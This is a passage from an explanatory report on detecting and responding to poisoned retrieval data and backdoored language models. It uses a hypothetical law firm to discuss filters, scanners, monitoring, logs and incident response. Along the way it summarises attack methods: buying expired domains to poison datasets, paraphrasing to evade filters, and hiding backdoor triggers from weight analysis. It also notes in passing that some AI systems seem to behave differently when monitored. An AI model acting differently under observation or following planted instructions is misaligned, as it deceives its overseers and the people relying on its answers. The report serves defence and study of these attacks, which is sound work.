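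The firm should also hash the passages in the index. Otherwise an intruder could alter a passage there and leave the original memo untouched.

A hash gives no protection if the intruder can also replace the recorded hash. A digital signature makes this harder because the signer's software combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. An intruder without the secret key can change the memo but cannot sign the new version as the partner. The guidance recommends signing the original data and having whoever changes it sign the revision.

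The log of changes is append-only, which means that people can add entries but not edit old ones. One common design puts the hash of each entry into the next:

hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁),

where H is the hash function. Altering an old entry changes every hash after it, so an intruder would have to rewrite the rest of the log and every copy of it. The guidance also recommends checking a training database's certificate before each training run and abandoning the run if the check fails.

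Hashes can also stop attackers from poisoning training data through expired domain names. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, with no copies of the pages or images. When the owner of a listed site lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put something else at the address. According to the NSA guidance, an attacker can often buy enough of these names to poison a dataset for about $1,000, and for one image collection the price was $60. If the compilers publish a hash of each original item, developers can discard any that have changed. This doesn't work for a general crawl of the web, because there is no approved earlier version to compare with.

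None of these checks shows that a file was truthful when someone signed it. If a clerk files a rejected draft as the final memo, the draft's hash will match for as long as the firm keeps it. The supplier's lawyers can put a valid signature on a misleading letter. According to the guidance, content credentials (signed labels recording where a picture or other file came from and who edited it) help to establish that a file is authentic, but not that its content is "true".

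### Looking for text that does not fit

Software can find a false document that nobody has altered only by examining its content. The NSA guidance recommends anomaly detection, which removes data that differ statistically from the rest. This should work better against gibberish than against a false memo in good legal English, which may be unusual only in its conclusion. Xu and colleagues found that newer attacks use fluent text that resembles the rest of the collection, while many defences still rely on poison looking odd.

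Developers can also compare sources. For data from the open web, the guidance suggests that a developer might trust a picture's caption only if the two appear together on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. But websites that agree are not always independent, as the Pravda network shows.

Evidence from a few months later also weakens the guidance's recommendation to add clean data until it outnumbers a small amount of poison. When Souly and colleagues tested backdoors, extra clean data made almost no difference.

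### Two filters for retrieved passages

A filter can also check passages after the search has found them and before the model reads them. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combined three checks:

- **Clustering** sorts the retrieved passages into three groups by meaning, using a second embedding model, and keeps the largest group.
- **The overlap check** discards a passage if its opening nearly repeats the question, because attackers often copy the question to rank highly.
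- **The consistency check** has an LLM answer from its own knowledge, then drops passages that strongly contradict that answer, unless they show signs of a genuine update.

The team tested the filter on 100 questions each from Natural Questions, MS MARCO (real search queries) and HotpotQA (questions that require facts from more than one document). For each question, they planted five false passages, and the system retrieved 50 passages in total. Clustering and the overlap check together cut the attack's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO and from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA.

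Most of the improvement came from the overlap check, which works only if the attacker copies the question. When the researchers paraphrased the question instead, nearly all the planted passages still reached the top 50, and the overlap check caught almost none. The attack then succeeded on 32% of the Natural Questions sample. Adding the consistency check reduced this to 15%, but each answer took 16 to 19 seconds longer.

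The filter also discarded a lot of genuine text. In the paraphrasing test, clustering removed about 17 of the 50 passages but left half of the planted ones, which implies that it rejected about 32% of the genuine passages on Natural Questions and 27% on HotpotQA. A system that retrieves 50 passages may be able to do without them. When the system retrieved only five, the attack succeeded on at least 85% of questions, probably in part because five planted passages could make up all the retrieved text.

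Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, rely on agreement among the passages. Their filter uses a separate small model and records its internal state, a long list of numbers, after it processes the question alone and again after it processes the question with each passage. The difference,

shiftᵢ = state(question, passageᵢ) − state(question),

represents what the passage adds. The filter subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds the centre of what remains. It uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others, because a few extreme passages cannot pull it far. Passages a long way from the centre count as suspicious.

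The researchers tested the filter with three small open models on the same three question sets, with one planted passage among ten. The filter cut the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate from 32–61% to 3–11%. With one of the models, Mistral 7B, the filter wrongly flagged 1–6% of genuine passages and missed 5–10% of planted ones.

The low rate of wrong flags understates how much genuine text the model loses. The filter passes on at most five of the ten passages, so at least four of the nine genuine ones never reach the model. Quan and colleagues call the loss of accuracy without an attack negligible, which is fair for Mistral 7B, where it was at most 5 points. But Llama 3.1 8B lost 7 points on Natural Questions, 14 on MS MARCO and 15 on HotpotQA.

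Quan and colleagues also prove that the filter removes all the planted passages if they are a minority and their shifts are far enough from those of the genuine ones. In practice, a false passage may not meet the second condition. Once four or five of the ten passages were planted, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one. In the earlier example at Calder & Rowe, three of the five retrieved passages were planted, so this filter might have kept them and removed the partner's memo.

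A filter based on agreement could cause trouble at a law firm even without an attack. If four passages explain why courts uphold liability caps and the fifth is last month's judgment striking one down, the filter could discard the judgment as an outlier, although it is the passage the hospitals need.

### Why most alarms would be false

The researchers tested how well these filters catch poison by planting some for every question. In a firm's index, almost everything is genuine. Suppose Calder & Rowe's index holds 1,000,000 passages, 50 of them poisoned. The firm scans it with a detector that catches 95% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

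real alarms = 50 × 0.95 ≈ 47

false alarms = 999,950 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

The detector raises about 10,047 alarms, of which about one in 200 is real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take a lawyer about 840 hours, or 21 40-hour weeks. After dismissing about 200 false alarms for each real one, the lawyer may well dismiss the real ones too.

Catching every poisoned passage would hardly help, because it would add only two or three real alarms. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would help more, but about 21 of every 22 alarms would still be false. It is probably easier to reduce the number of genuine passages the detector has to check, and provenance records make this possible.

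Suppose the firm can vouch for 980,000 passages. Some come from judgments whose hashes match the publisher's copies, and others from memos that a named lawyer has read and signed. The firm then scans only the remaining 20,000, which come from new documents, outsiders' letters and old files of uncertain origin.

| What the firm scans | Poisoned passages scanned | Alarms | Real alarms | Share that are real |
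|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole index | 50 | 10,047 | 47 | 1 in 200 |
| Unvouched passages, if they include all the poison | 50 | 247 | 47 | 1 in 5 |
| Unvouched passages, if ten poisoned ones have been vouched for | 40 | 238 | 38 | 1 in 6 |

Checking 247 alarms takes about 21 hours. After that, the firm can scan new documents as they arrive. If it adds 500 passages daily, the detector will raise about five false alarms a day, which one person can easily check.

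In the last row of the table, the detector never checks the ten poisoned passages that someone has vouched for, so vouching carelessly for a passage is worse than not vouching for it at all. A lawyer should read a memo before signing it, and the firm should still scan a random sample of the vouched-for material.

A filter that silently removes passages before the model reads them needs no reviewer, but its mistakes are harder to notice. If it wrongly removes 1% of genuine passages and the system retrieves ten passages per question, about 10% of ordinary questions would lose at least one genuine passage.

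### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

An investigator who starts with a doubtful answer has far fewer passages to check, perhaps only ten if the log lists those the model received. The simplest test is to remove one passage at a time and ask the question again. If the answer changes only when a partner's memo is removed, that memo probably caused the doubtful answer.

This test can fail if two planted passages make the same false claim, because either one alone may be enough to produce the answer. The investigator then has to remove passages in pairs, and ten passages make 45 pairs. The investigator also has to repeat each test several times, because the model's answers can vary.

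Researchers have begun to trace bad answers to stored passages automatically, and Xu and colleagues describe two methods for doing so. One, RAGForensics, uses an LLM to judge which passages were responsible, but someone must first suspect that the answer is bad.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that looks for poisoned passages before the system answers. TRACE measures how much a small change to each word in a passage would alter the model's probability of beginning its response with "Yes, the answer is:". It then checks whether the same influential words recur across several passages, as they usually do when an attacker plants five passages to support one false answer.

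The researchers tested TRACE on six small models, with five passages per question. On three of those models, TRACE in a balanced setting detected about 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. In a more sensitive setting, it identified at least part of the attacker's intended answer in about 90% of cases on two question sets and more than 70% on HotpotQA. An investigator could then search the rest of the index for that answer.

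TRACE measures repetition, but true statements are often repeated too. Its false alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 questions where at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer. A single planted memo would probably go undetected, because other passages would not repeat its claim. The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a firm that rents its model doesn't have.

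Once the investigator has found the passage, the provenance record shows who filed it and what else that person filed. Calder & Rowe might then have to read 40 documents instead of searching a million passages.

### Scanning a model for a backdoor

A backdoored model is harder to investigate because the backdoor is spread across billions of weights rather than contained in a document that someone could find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduces a scanner designed to recover the trigger. The scanner needs the model's files, so it works only on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights.

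Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. When prompted with only the special markers that normally frame a conversation, they often output pieces of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects this text and picks out phrases that might be triggers.

The scanner then tests how the model responds to each phrase. A real trigger makes the output unusually predictable. It also changes the model's attention, which determines how strongly each part of a prompt affects the next token. As a result, the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

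*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details of the scanner. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same response, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger from most of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered.

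These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. If the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, the chance of seeing no false alarms among 13 would still be

0.8¹³ ≈ 5.5%.

The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the tests also say little about the biggest commercial models.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner is less reliable when the triggered response varies. It may also miss a trigger that is a subject or a style, because there is no fixed phrase to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 text samples from the model was related to the backdoor.

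Some poisoned models have no trigger, such as a model that always writes code with the same security hole. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that searching for a trigger cannot work in such cases. A tester has to examine the code the model writes.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) searched for triggers in about 800 backdoored models they had built, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender has the model's weights and knows which harmful behaviour to look for. Adding each of about 24,000 candidate triggers to some 150 prompts revealed the real trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

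But the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could test every token, which would take 3.6 million prompts at this scale. Testing every pair of tokens would mean 576 million candidates, with 150 prompts for each. Faster search methods found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model break its safety rules, but never found the planted trigger.

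Hughes and colleagues also found that poisoning could make a model unusually easy to jailbreak in general. They suggest treating this as a warning sign even if nobody can find the trigger. It is weak evidence of poisoning, because poor safety training can also make a model easy to jailbreak.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to recover part of a backdoor's trigger from the model's weights, without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the model's entire vocabulary. Both models used were tiny by current standards, with under half a billion parameters. An attacker who knows about the method can train the model to hide the evidence. In eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights, but other candidates ranked above it overall.

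Recognising a backdoor as it activates may be easier than finding its trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which a simple classifier detected from a model's internal activity that the model was about to misbehave. The classifier scored above 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so it may score lower on a real attacker's. A model's provider could run such a classifier, but its clients could not.

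### What a client of a closed model can test

Calder & Rowe can send questions to its rented model and read the answers. That is enough for some useful tests:

| Test | What it might reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions with known answers, without retrieving documents | A falsehood that needs no trigger | Subjects outside the test, and most backdoors |
| Change only the names of parties or products in a question | A bias for or against one of them | Names the firm did not try |
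| Give the same question and passages to another provider's model | An error peculiar to one model | A false passage that misleads both |
| Compare the model before and after the firm's own fine-tuning | Phrases that the model has learned to repeat | A bias that it expresses in different words each time |

A hospital can also check medical answers against a knowledge graph, as the team at NYU Langone did.

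In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) compare a model before and after fine-tuning to detect whether the fine-tuning planted a bias in one kind of task. For example, the model might mention a particular place whenever it writes a story. Their software gives both versions of the model prompts from 141 tasks and finds the three tasks on which the versions' predictions differ most. It then looks for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the new version's answers on one of those tasks but never in the old version's.

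The method was tested on 216 poisoned models, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. It found planted content across a range of settings and raised few false alarms on clean models. It worked best against strong attacks. A bias that affected 20% of answers would fall well below the 60% threshold.

The comparison doesn't require the weights, but it does require the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step, so the firm would have to choose a fine-tuning service that reveals them. The comparison also requires the model as it was before fine-tuning, which means it cannot show whether the provider's original model was already poisoned.

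A client cannot rule out a backdoor with a rare trigger by asking the model questions, so it also depends on the provider's checks. The NSA guidance advises organisations to consider asking for formal certification that a model's training data contained no known compromised data. A provider could truthfully certify this without ever having looked for poisoned data, so the guidance also says that providers should ideally describe how they filter data and supply evidence that the filtering works. Calder & Rowe could ask how many backdoors the provider had planted in test models and how many of those its checks had found.

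## What do organisations watch while a system is in use, and what can that reveal?

A provider's checks cover the model as it was on the day of the test, but Calder & Rowe's documents, prompts and connectors keep changing, so the firm also has to monitor the system while its lawyers use it. Monitoring can show that answers have changed, and often which part of the system caused the change. It rarely shows whether anyone meant to do harm. A person who reads a few hundred randomly chosen answers will also usually miss a fault that affects one answer in 10,000.

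### How far monitoring has developed

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, surveyed the field for NIST. They held three workshops with specialists from government, industry and universities in April and May 2025, and reviewed 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six categories:

| Category | What it checks | Example at Calder & Rowe |
|---|---|---|
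| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Answers to a set of test questions |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Response times and failed requests |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | How often lawyers correct an answer |
| Security | Where attack or misuse is possible | Attempts to open barred files |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Use of client data in approved tools only |
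| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether clients get better advice |

Security monitoring may miss the first sign of an attack. A planted memo, for example, would probably make the system's answers worse, and the lawyers who noticed might not think to tell the security team. One workshop participant said it was still unclear where to report a model's odd behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

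The survey offers little help with catching tampering. Its security section lists only one barrier specific to security, which is that some AI systems seem to behave differently when monitored. That problem concerns deceptive models, but Calder & Rowe also has to worry about outsiders who plant documents or edit prompts. Security made up a larger share of the material from the papers than of the workshop comments, so researchers may be giving it more attention than the people who run these systems are.

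Participants were still asking basic questions about drift, such as how to tell when a model has become stale and whether anyone had measured its performance at the start. Without that baseline, a firm cannot tell whether the model's error rate has changed. Even in medicine, a review of AI health tools registered with the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, found that only 9% had a plan for monitoring after release (cited in Dolin, Li and colleagues, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, 2025). Stanford HAI's policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) adds that most AI systems used in radiology lack robust performance monitoring.

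### What some hospitals measure

Stanford's hospitals have published one of the more detailed accounts of monitoring, *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026). Their ChatEHR system lets staff ask an LLM about a patient's record and runs seven fixed tasks, such as screening patients for a transfer. Each new fixed task gets a set of test cases with answers that clinicians have agreed on, and the team reruns these cases whenever a provider updates or withdraws a model.

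The team also periodically fetches some of the test patients' records again and compares them with the originals to catch retrieval faults and changes in how staff document care. This could also expose a record that an intruder had altered, but only if the patient was in the test set.

Open conversation is harder to test because nobody knows in advance what users will ask. The team logs response times, errors and usage, and it checked a 10% sample of conversations from September to December 2025. The sample contained 719 summaries of patients' records. The team found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it.

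This is a useful baseline for ordinary errors, but it would not reveal a small attack. If an attacker added one false claim to one summary in 100, the average would rise only from 2.33 to 2.34. The method would also miss a falsified record, because it only checks summaries against the record.

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework Stanford applies to all its AI systems. A monitoring plan specifies each measure, when staff will review it, who must act if it changes and what that person should do. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the cost may be a problem for hospitals with fewer resources.

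Other hospitals have chosen different measures. Vanderbilt built a dashboard that tracks accuracy, fairness and drift. Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* reports that several other health systems are joining a network to develop the dashboard. In *IMPACC Monitoring*, the University of California, San Francisco, describes how it chose measures for its AI scribe, software that drafts notes from consultations. The university started with safety, equity and the effect on staff's work.

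*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) tracked who used Scout, a health-record search tool at Duke, and what they used it for, but did not reassess the tool's accuracy. Scout links every claim in an answer to its source in the record, which would make it easier to trace a false claim. Usage figures alone would not reveal false claims, because a tool that gives wrong answers can remain popular.

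### What a useful log holds

When a measure changes, someone has to find out why, and the log is usually the place to start. Microsoft lists the common fields in its audit log for Copilot. They cover some of what Calder & Rowe would need:

| What an investigator needs | Why | What Copilot's audit log records |
|---|---|---|
| User and time | To find out whose account asked | Both |
| Versions of the model and system prompt | To see whether an update came just before the change | Versions of the model and the agent |
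| Retrieved passages | To see what the model read | The files and emails, but not the passages |
| Tool calls | To see what the assistant did | Plug-ins, and whether Copilot read, created or modified each file |
| Question and answer | To see what the user saw | An identifier for each message |
| Later corrections | To find similar mistakes | No common field |

The log also marks prompts and documents in which Microsoft's software has detected an attack. Attacks that the software misses are not marked, and EchoLeak got past one of Microsoft's detectors.

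Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that the audit log is designed to hold only metadata, or details about each exchange, and not the text of the questions and answers. Investigators can collect the prompts through a separate Microsoft tool for legal searches.

Calder & Rowe would have to combine several logs to follow one question. The assistant logs the question, the cloud store logs the search, the publisher logs the request for a judgment, and the mail server logs any email. Rao and colleagues list such fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. The firm could number each question and have its own systems record the number, but it would need the publisher's help to add it to the publisher's log.

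Logs can also have gaps. Security researcher Zack Korman reported that users could get Microsoft 365 Copilot to open and summarise files without creating an audit entry, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. Microsoft reportedly fixed the flaw on 17 August 2025 and chose not to notify customers. An investigator who relied on logs from before the fix might wrongly conclude that nobody had used Copilot to read a particular file.

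### The privacy cost of keeping logs

A full log holds a second copy of client secrets, and removing names may not be enough to protect them. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from research on AI agents that the times and details of activity can still identify a user.

Reviewing the log can breach confidentiality, because a reviewer who reads a random sample of answers could see information that the firm keeps separate between client teams. The firm would have to divide its log and its reviewers the same way it divides its client files.

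Deleting logs quickly protects clients but can destroy evidence. Microsoft offers audit logs for other companies' AI applications and keeps them for 180 days. Organisations in the IBM study took an average of 183 days to identify a breach, so log entries from the first days of a breach might already be gone by then.

One compromise is to keep the full text for a few months, with access limited to a few people, and a shorter record for several years. The shorter record could contain the versions of the model and prompt, the destination of each tool call and a hash of each retrieved passage. If someone later questioned an answer, the firm could use the hashes to confirm which version of a memo the model had read, as long as the firm still had the memo.

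A firm has no log when a lawyer consults an AI service through a personal account. Workshop participants described this as a real difficulty, and very intrusive monitoring might encourage lawyers to use personal accounts more.

### What the warning signals can mean

Every common warning signal has innocent explanations as well as malicious ones:

| Signal | Possible attack | Innocent explanation | What to check first |
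|---|---|---|---|
| A passage in the index matches no filed document | An intruder wrote to the index | A software fault | The account that added it |
| One new source dominates answers | Someone planted it | A court has issued a leading judgment | Who filed it and which questions retrieve it |
| Answers to test questions change | Someone altered a prompt or document | The provider updated the model | The record of changes |
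| The assistant contacts an unfamiliar address | Data theft | Staff added a connector | What it sent and who approved the connector |
| Token use jumps | A thief is using a stolen key | More staff are using the system | Which accounts caused the rise |

A passage with no matching document is probably the clearest signal, because a working system should rarely produce such a passage. But checking for such passages would not catch a false letter that a clerk filed in the usual way.

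Token use is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Parkview, an American health system, used roughly 60,000 tokens a month before October 2025 and 2 million by the end of that month, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI pilot era is over for health systems*. The increase came from a planned launch for which Parkview had trained its staff. A thief who used 50,000 tokens a month would have nearly doubled the old total but added only 2.5% to the new one. A firm should track each account separately so that growth elsewhere doesn't hide theft.

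Automatic retries can also hide a problem. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperscribe, an AI scribe from the software company Canvas Medical. In tests, 6.6% of attempts to write a note ran into an error, but retries fixed most of them and 99.6% of attempts eventually succeeded. If the error rate doubled and retries worked equally well, 99.2% would still succeed. A firm that counted only finished notes would barely notice the increase in errors, so it should log first attempts too.

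### Measuring a shift in sources

Banks use models to predict which borrowers will default, but may have to wait a year to find out whether a prediction was right. Meanwhile, they use a standard method to check whether their current mix of customers differs from the mix whose data they used to build the model. Similarly, Calder & Rowe may not learn whether its advice on a liability cap was right until a court rules.

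The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

The sum runs over all the categories. Suppose the firm sorts the sources that its assistant cites into three categories:

| Source | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40 / 0.50) ≈ 0.022 |
| The firm's memos | 30% | 30% | 0 |
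| Outsiders' letters | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30 / 0.20) ≈ 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

Banks customarily treat a value below 0.1 as little change and one above 0.25 as a significant change. A result of 0.063 would therefore raise no alert, even though a tenth of all citations have moved from judgments to letters written by outsiders. That shift could matter a great deal to a client, so the firm should choose its own alert level.

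It should also take the number of citations into account. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) gives a formula for how far the index moves by chance. If nothing has really changed,

PSI ~ (1/n + 1/m) × χ² with B − 1 degrees of freedom,

where n and m are the numbers of citations in the two periods, B is the number of categories and χ² is a standard statistical distribution. With three categories, the index exceeds 5.99 × (1/n + 1/m) only 5% of the time. That is 0.12 with 100 citations in each period and 0.012 with 1,000. A result of 0.063 could therefore easily be chance in the smaller sample but almost certainly isn't in the larger one. In practice the firm would need more citations than this suggests, because several in the same answer are not independent.

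Very large samples cause the opposite problem. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) discusses how statistical tests become misleading when a bank has a huge number of customers, because even a trivial difference can then look significant. The bank has to ask whether the change is large enough to matter, as well as whether it is real.

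The index can also miss a change if its categories are too broad. If a planted memo replaces a genuine one in the assistant's answers, the share of "the firm's memos" stays the same and the index remains at zero. Counting individual sources would reveal the change. If one source rose from 0.1% of citations to 5% and the rest shrank in proportion, the index would be about 0.19. The formula would divide by zero for a source the assistant had never cited before, so the firm should list new sources separately.

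A high value still doesn't show what caused it. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender checks everyone's credit record for marketing. Each check counts as an enquiry, so every customer looks riskier although nobody's finances have changed. Calder & Rowe could cause a similar false alarm by renaming a folder.

### Fixed test questions

A more direct method is to ask the assistant the same questions every week and compare the answers. The firm could write 100 questions on its most valuable areas of work, with the expected answer and main source for each. It should ask each question several times, and keep the questions secret so that an attacker can't make sure those answers stay correct.

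Shah, Hines and colleagues tested seven versions of Hyperscribe on 823 cases, at about $3,600 per version. Clinicians' time was the bigger expense, since 20 of them spent 919 hours preparing the scoring criteria.

As with medical benchmarks, an average score can hide a targeted attack, so the firm should look at the answers to individual questions. Two new wrong answers that both concern liability caps and cite the same letter are much more suspicious than two on unrelated subjects.

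### Telling an attack from other changes

The speed of a change can be an unreliable sign of its cause. The NSA guidance suggests that gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. But Hyperscribe's median score stayed between 83% and 84% through four versions, then jumped to about 95% in the next, when the team switched to newer models. This abrupt change was a harmless improvement. An attacker could also work slowly, for example by adding one misleading letter a month.

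Changing one part of the system at a time is more informative. Calder & Rowe could keep a frozen copy of its index from a date when the firm had checked the contents. Each week, the firm would put the test questions to the assistant twice, once with the frozen copy and once with the live index. It would also track which subjects its lawyers ask about.

| Cause | Answers with the frozen index | Answers with the live index | Subjects lawyers ask about |
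|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's model update | Change | Change | Same |
| Edited system prompt | Change | Change | Same |
| Planted or altered document | Same | Change, usually on one subject | Same |
| Gradual build-up of outdated documents | Same | Change slowly | Same |
| New kinds of cases | Same | Same | Change |

A model update and an edited prompt produce the same pattern, so the firm would repeat the test with the last approved prompt. If the old answers return, the prompt is the cause. If they don't, the firm can check the log for a new model version, and ask the provider if none is listed.

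Organisations can also compare tools that share a model to help find the source of a problem. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) recommends monitoring general abilities, such as summarising, that one model uses in many tasks. If summaries get worse in three tools that share a model, the model is the likely cause, but if only one tool gets worse, the cause is more likely to be its prompt or documents.

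None of these comparisons would catch a change in the law, so a lawyer has to keep the expected answers up to date.

Even when the tests identify the right part of the system, they cannot establish motive. To tell a planted memo from a misfiled draft, the firm has to find out who added the document, whether that person had permission and why they did it.

### How many answers someone would have to read

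Many firms rely on a partner who reads a random sample of the assistant's work. If a share p of answers is bad, the number of reviews needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up. At five minutes per answer, the time rises quickly as the fault becomes rarer:

| Share of answers that are bad | Reviews needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
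| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,496 hours |

Random review can therefore find common faults but is impractical for rare ones. The review in the last row would take one person about 62 working weeks, and many attacks are designed to affect only a few answers. A backdoor may not appear in the sample if nobody used its trigger during the period under review.

Targeted tests need far fewer answers. Suppose one question in 5,000 names the hospitals' supplier, and a planted document makes the assistant answer half of those questions wrongly. The overall rate of bad answers is one in 10,000, so a random reviewer would have to read about 30,000. But if a tester asks five different questions that name the supplier, the chance of at least one wrong answer is

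1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%.

The tester has to guess what to ask about. Good candidates are subjects on which a wrong answer would benefit an opponent, such as liability caps in a large dispute. Before adding each batch of new documents from outsiders to the index, the firm could also ask questions about the subjects the documents cover, then repeat the same questions afterwards. These tests would still be very unlikely to find a backdoor with a meaningless trigger.

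### Do professionals notice wrong answers?

All of these review figures depend on reviewers recognising bad answers. Duke University's *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) notes that hospitals have traditionally relied on clinicians, patients and families to notice safety problems, but that AI risks are hard to detect this way.

People catch errors when they know the facts independently. One clinician using Hyperscribe had heard a patient describe her father's psychiatric problems, and so noticed that the tool had recorded them as the patient's own. An associate reading an answer drawn from an old memo usually has no independent knowledge of the subject.

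Users' ratings also suggest that people accept many imperfect answers. About two-thirds of the ratings for ChatEHR's summaries were positive, although half of the summaries in the 10% sample contained at least two unsupported claims. Some of those errors may have been too minor to matter, and only about 5% of users gave feedback. Participants in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore automatic requests for feedback unless they are unhappy.

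In a related test, Shah, Hines and colleagues asked clinicians who had studied the Hyperscribe cases to judge whether each was a real consultation or one that an AI had invented. The clinicians recognised 86.4% of the invented cases but only 63.5% of the real ones. Of the 313 times they called a case invented, they were right 95 times, or about 30%. This suggests that experts looking for fakes may raise many false alarms. However, the test did not measure whether they could spot bad advice, and nobody had designed the invented cases to deceive them.

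A second model can read every answer, which no partner could do. But *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that the reviewing model may perform well in one hospital and worse in another. The reviewing model needs its own logs, version records and regular checks. The paper recommends first running it in "silent mode", in which it assesses real cases but clinicians don't see the results.

At Calder & Rowe, a reviewing model would need to check each answer against another source, such as the publisher's database of judgments. Otherwise, it would approve answers that accurately repeated a planted memo.

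The firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in their samples, as long as no client receives those answers. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, they detect about 60%. Finding a fault that affects 1% of answers would then take 498 reviews instead of 299. Some of the planted errors should cite a convincing but false memo.

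## What should an organisation do when it finds an anomaly, and what must it do by law?

An organisation that confirms a fault has to repair the system, then correct the work already done with it. The repair is often quicker. Calder & Rowe might restore a clean index in a few days, but every letter that relied on a planted memo would still be wrong. The law gives the firm's clients only partial protection. Most breach rules concern personal data. The EU's main duties for high-risk AI don't start until December 2027, and they probably won't cover a law firm's research assistant.

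### The first day

Suppose the firm's weekly test turns up two new wrong answers on liability caps, both citing a memo under the retired partner's name. The same questions still get the old answers when run against the frozen copy of the index, so the fault is probably in the live index.

*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, advises responders to copy the evidence before they contain an incident. Calder & Rowe would copy the index, the system prompt, the agent memory and the logs. It should also save the wrong answers, because the model may answer the same question differently later. A hash of each copy and a record of everyone who handles it would help the firm show a court that nobody had changed the evidence. The barriers between client teams also apply to these copies.

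If the assistant is sending files to a stranger, the firm should cut the assistant's outgoing connections before copying the evidence. This would stop the leak and destroy little evidence. The firm should then finish copying before it deletes anything, because deleting the memo could destroy the most important evidence.

Some of the evidence may exist only on the provider's computers, so the firm should ask the provider that day to keep its records.

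If investigators use an AI tool to summarise thousands of log entries, it could follow any instructions the attacker has hidden in them. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends considering an isolated environment for such tools. The tool should also have no way to send data out.

The next step is to limit what the assistant can do. Calder & Rowe can hide the memo from searches without deleting it, stop adding documents from the same source and switch off the email and web connectors. Lawyers could still use the publisher's database of judgments directly. In the Coalition's sample plan, an engineer takes the model offline, an incident commander is accountable for the decision and the legal team advises. The firm should choose these people in advance, because an anomaly may appear the night before a hearing.

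### Cleaning an index and replacing a model

The provenance record shows that a contractor's account filed the memo on 2 March, seven weeks before the firm noticed it. The same account filed 11 other documents, which lawyers read and find genuine. If the contractor could only file documents, the firm can delete the memo's passages and embeddings and leave everything else in place.

If an intruder could write directly to the index, the firm can no longer trust the other passages. It could restore the copy from 1 March, but that copy would lack about 17,500 passages added since then (500 a day over 35 working days). The firm would have to screen these before adding them back, and a 1% false positive rate would mean about 15 hours of checking false alarms.

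Other parts of the system need different repairs:

| Poisoned part | Repair | How to check it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Delete the bad passages or restore a clean copy | Compare hashes with the clean copy | New documents based on the bad ones |
| System prompt | Restore the approved version | Compare the two texts | The access that let someone edit it |
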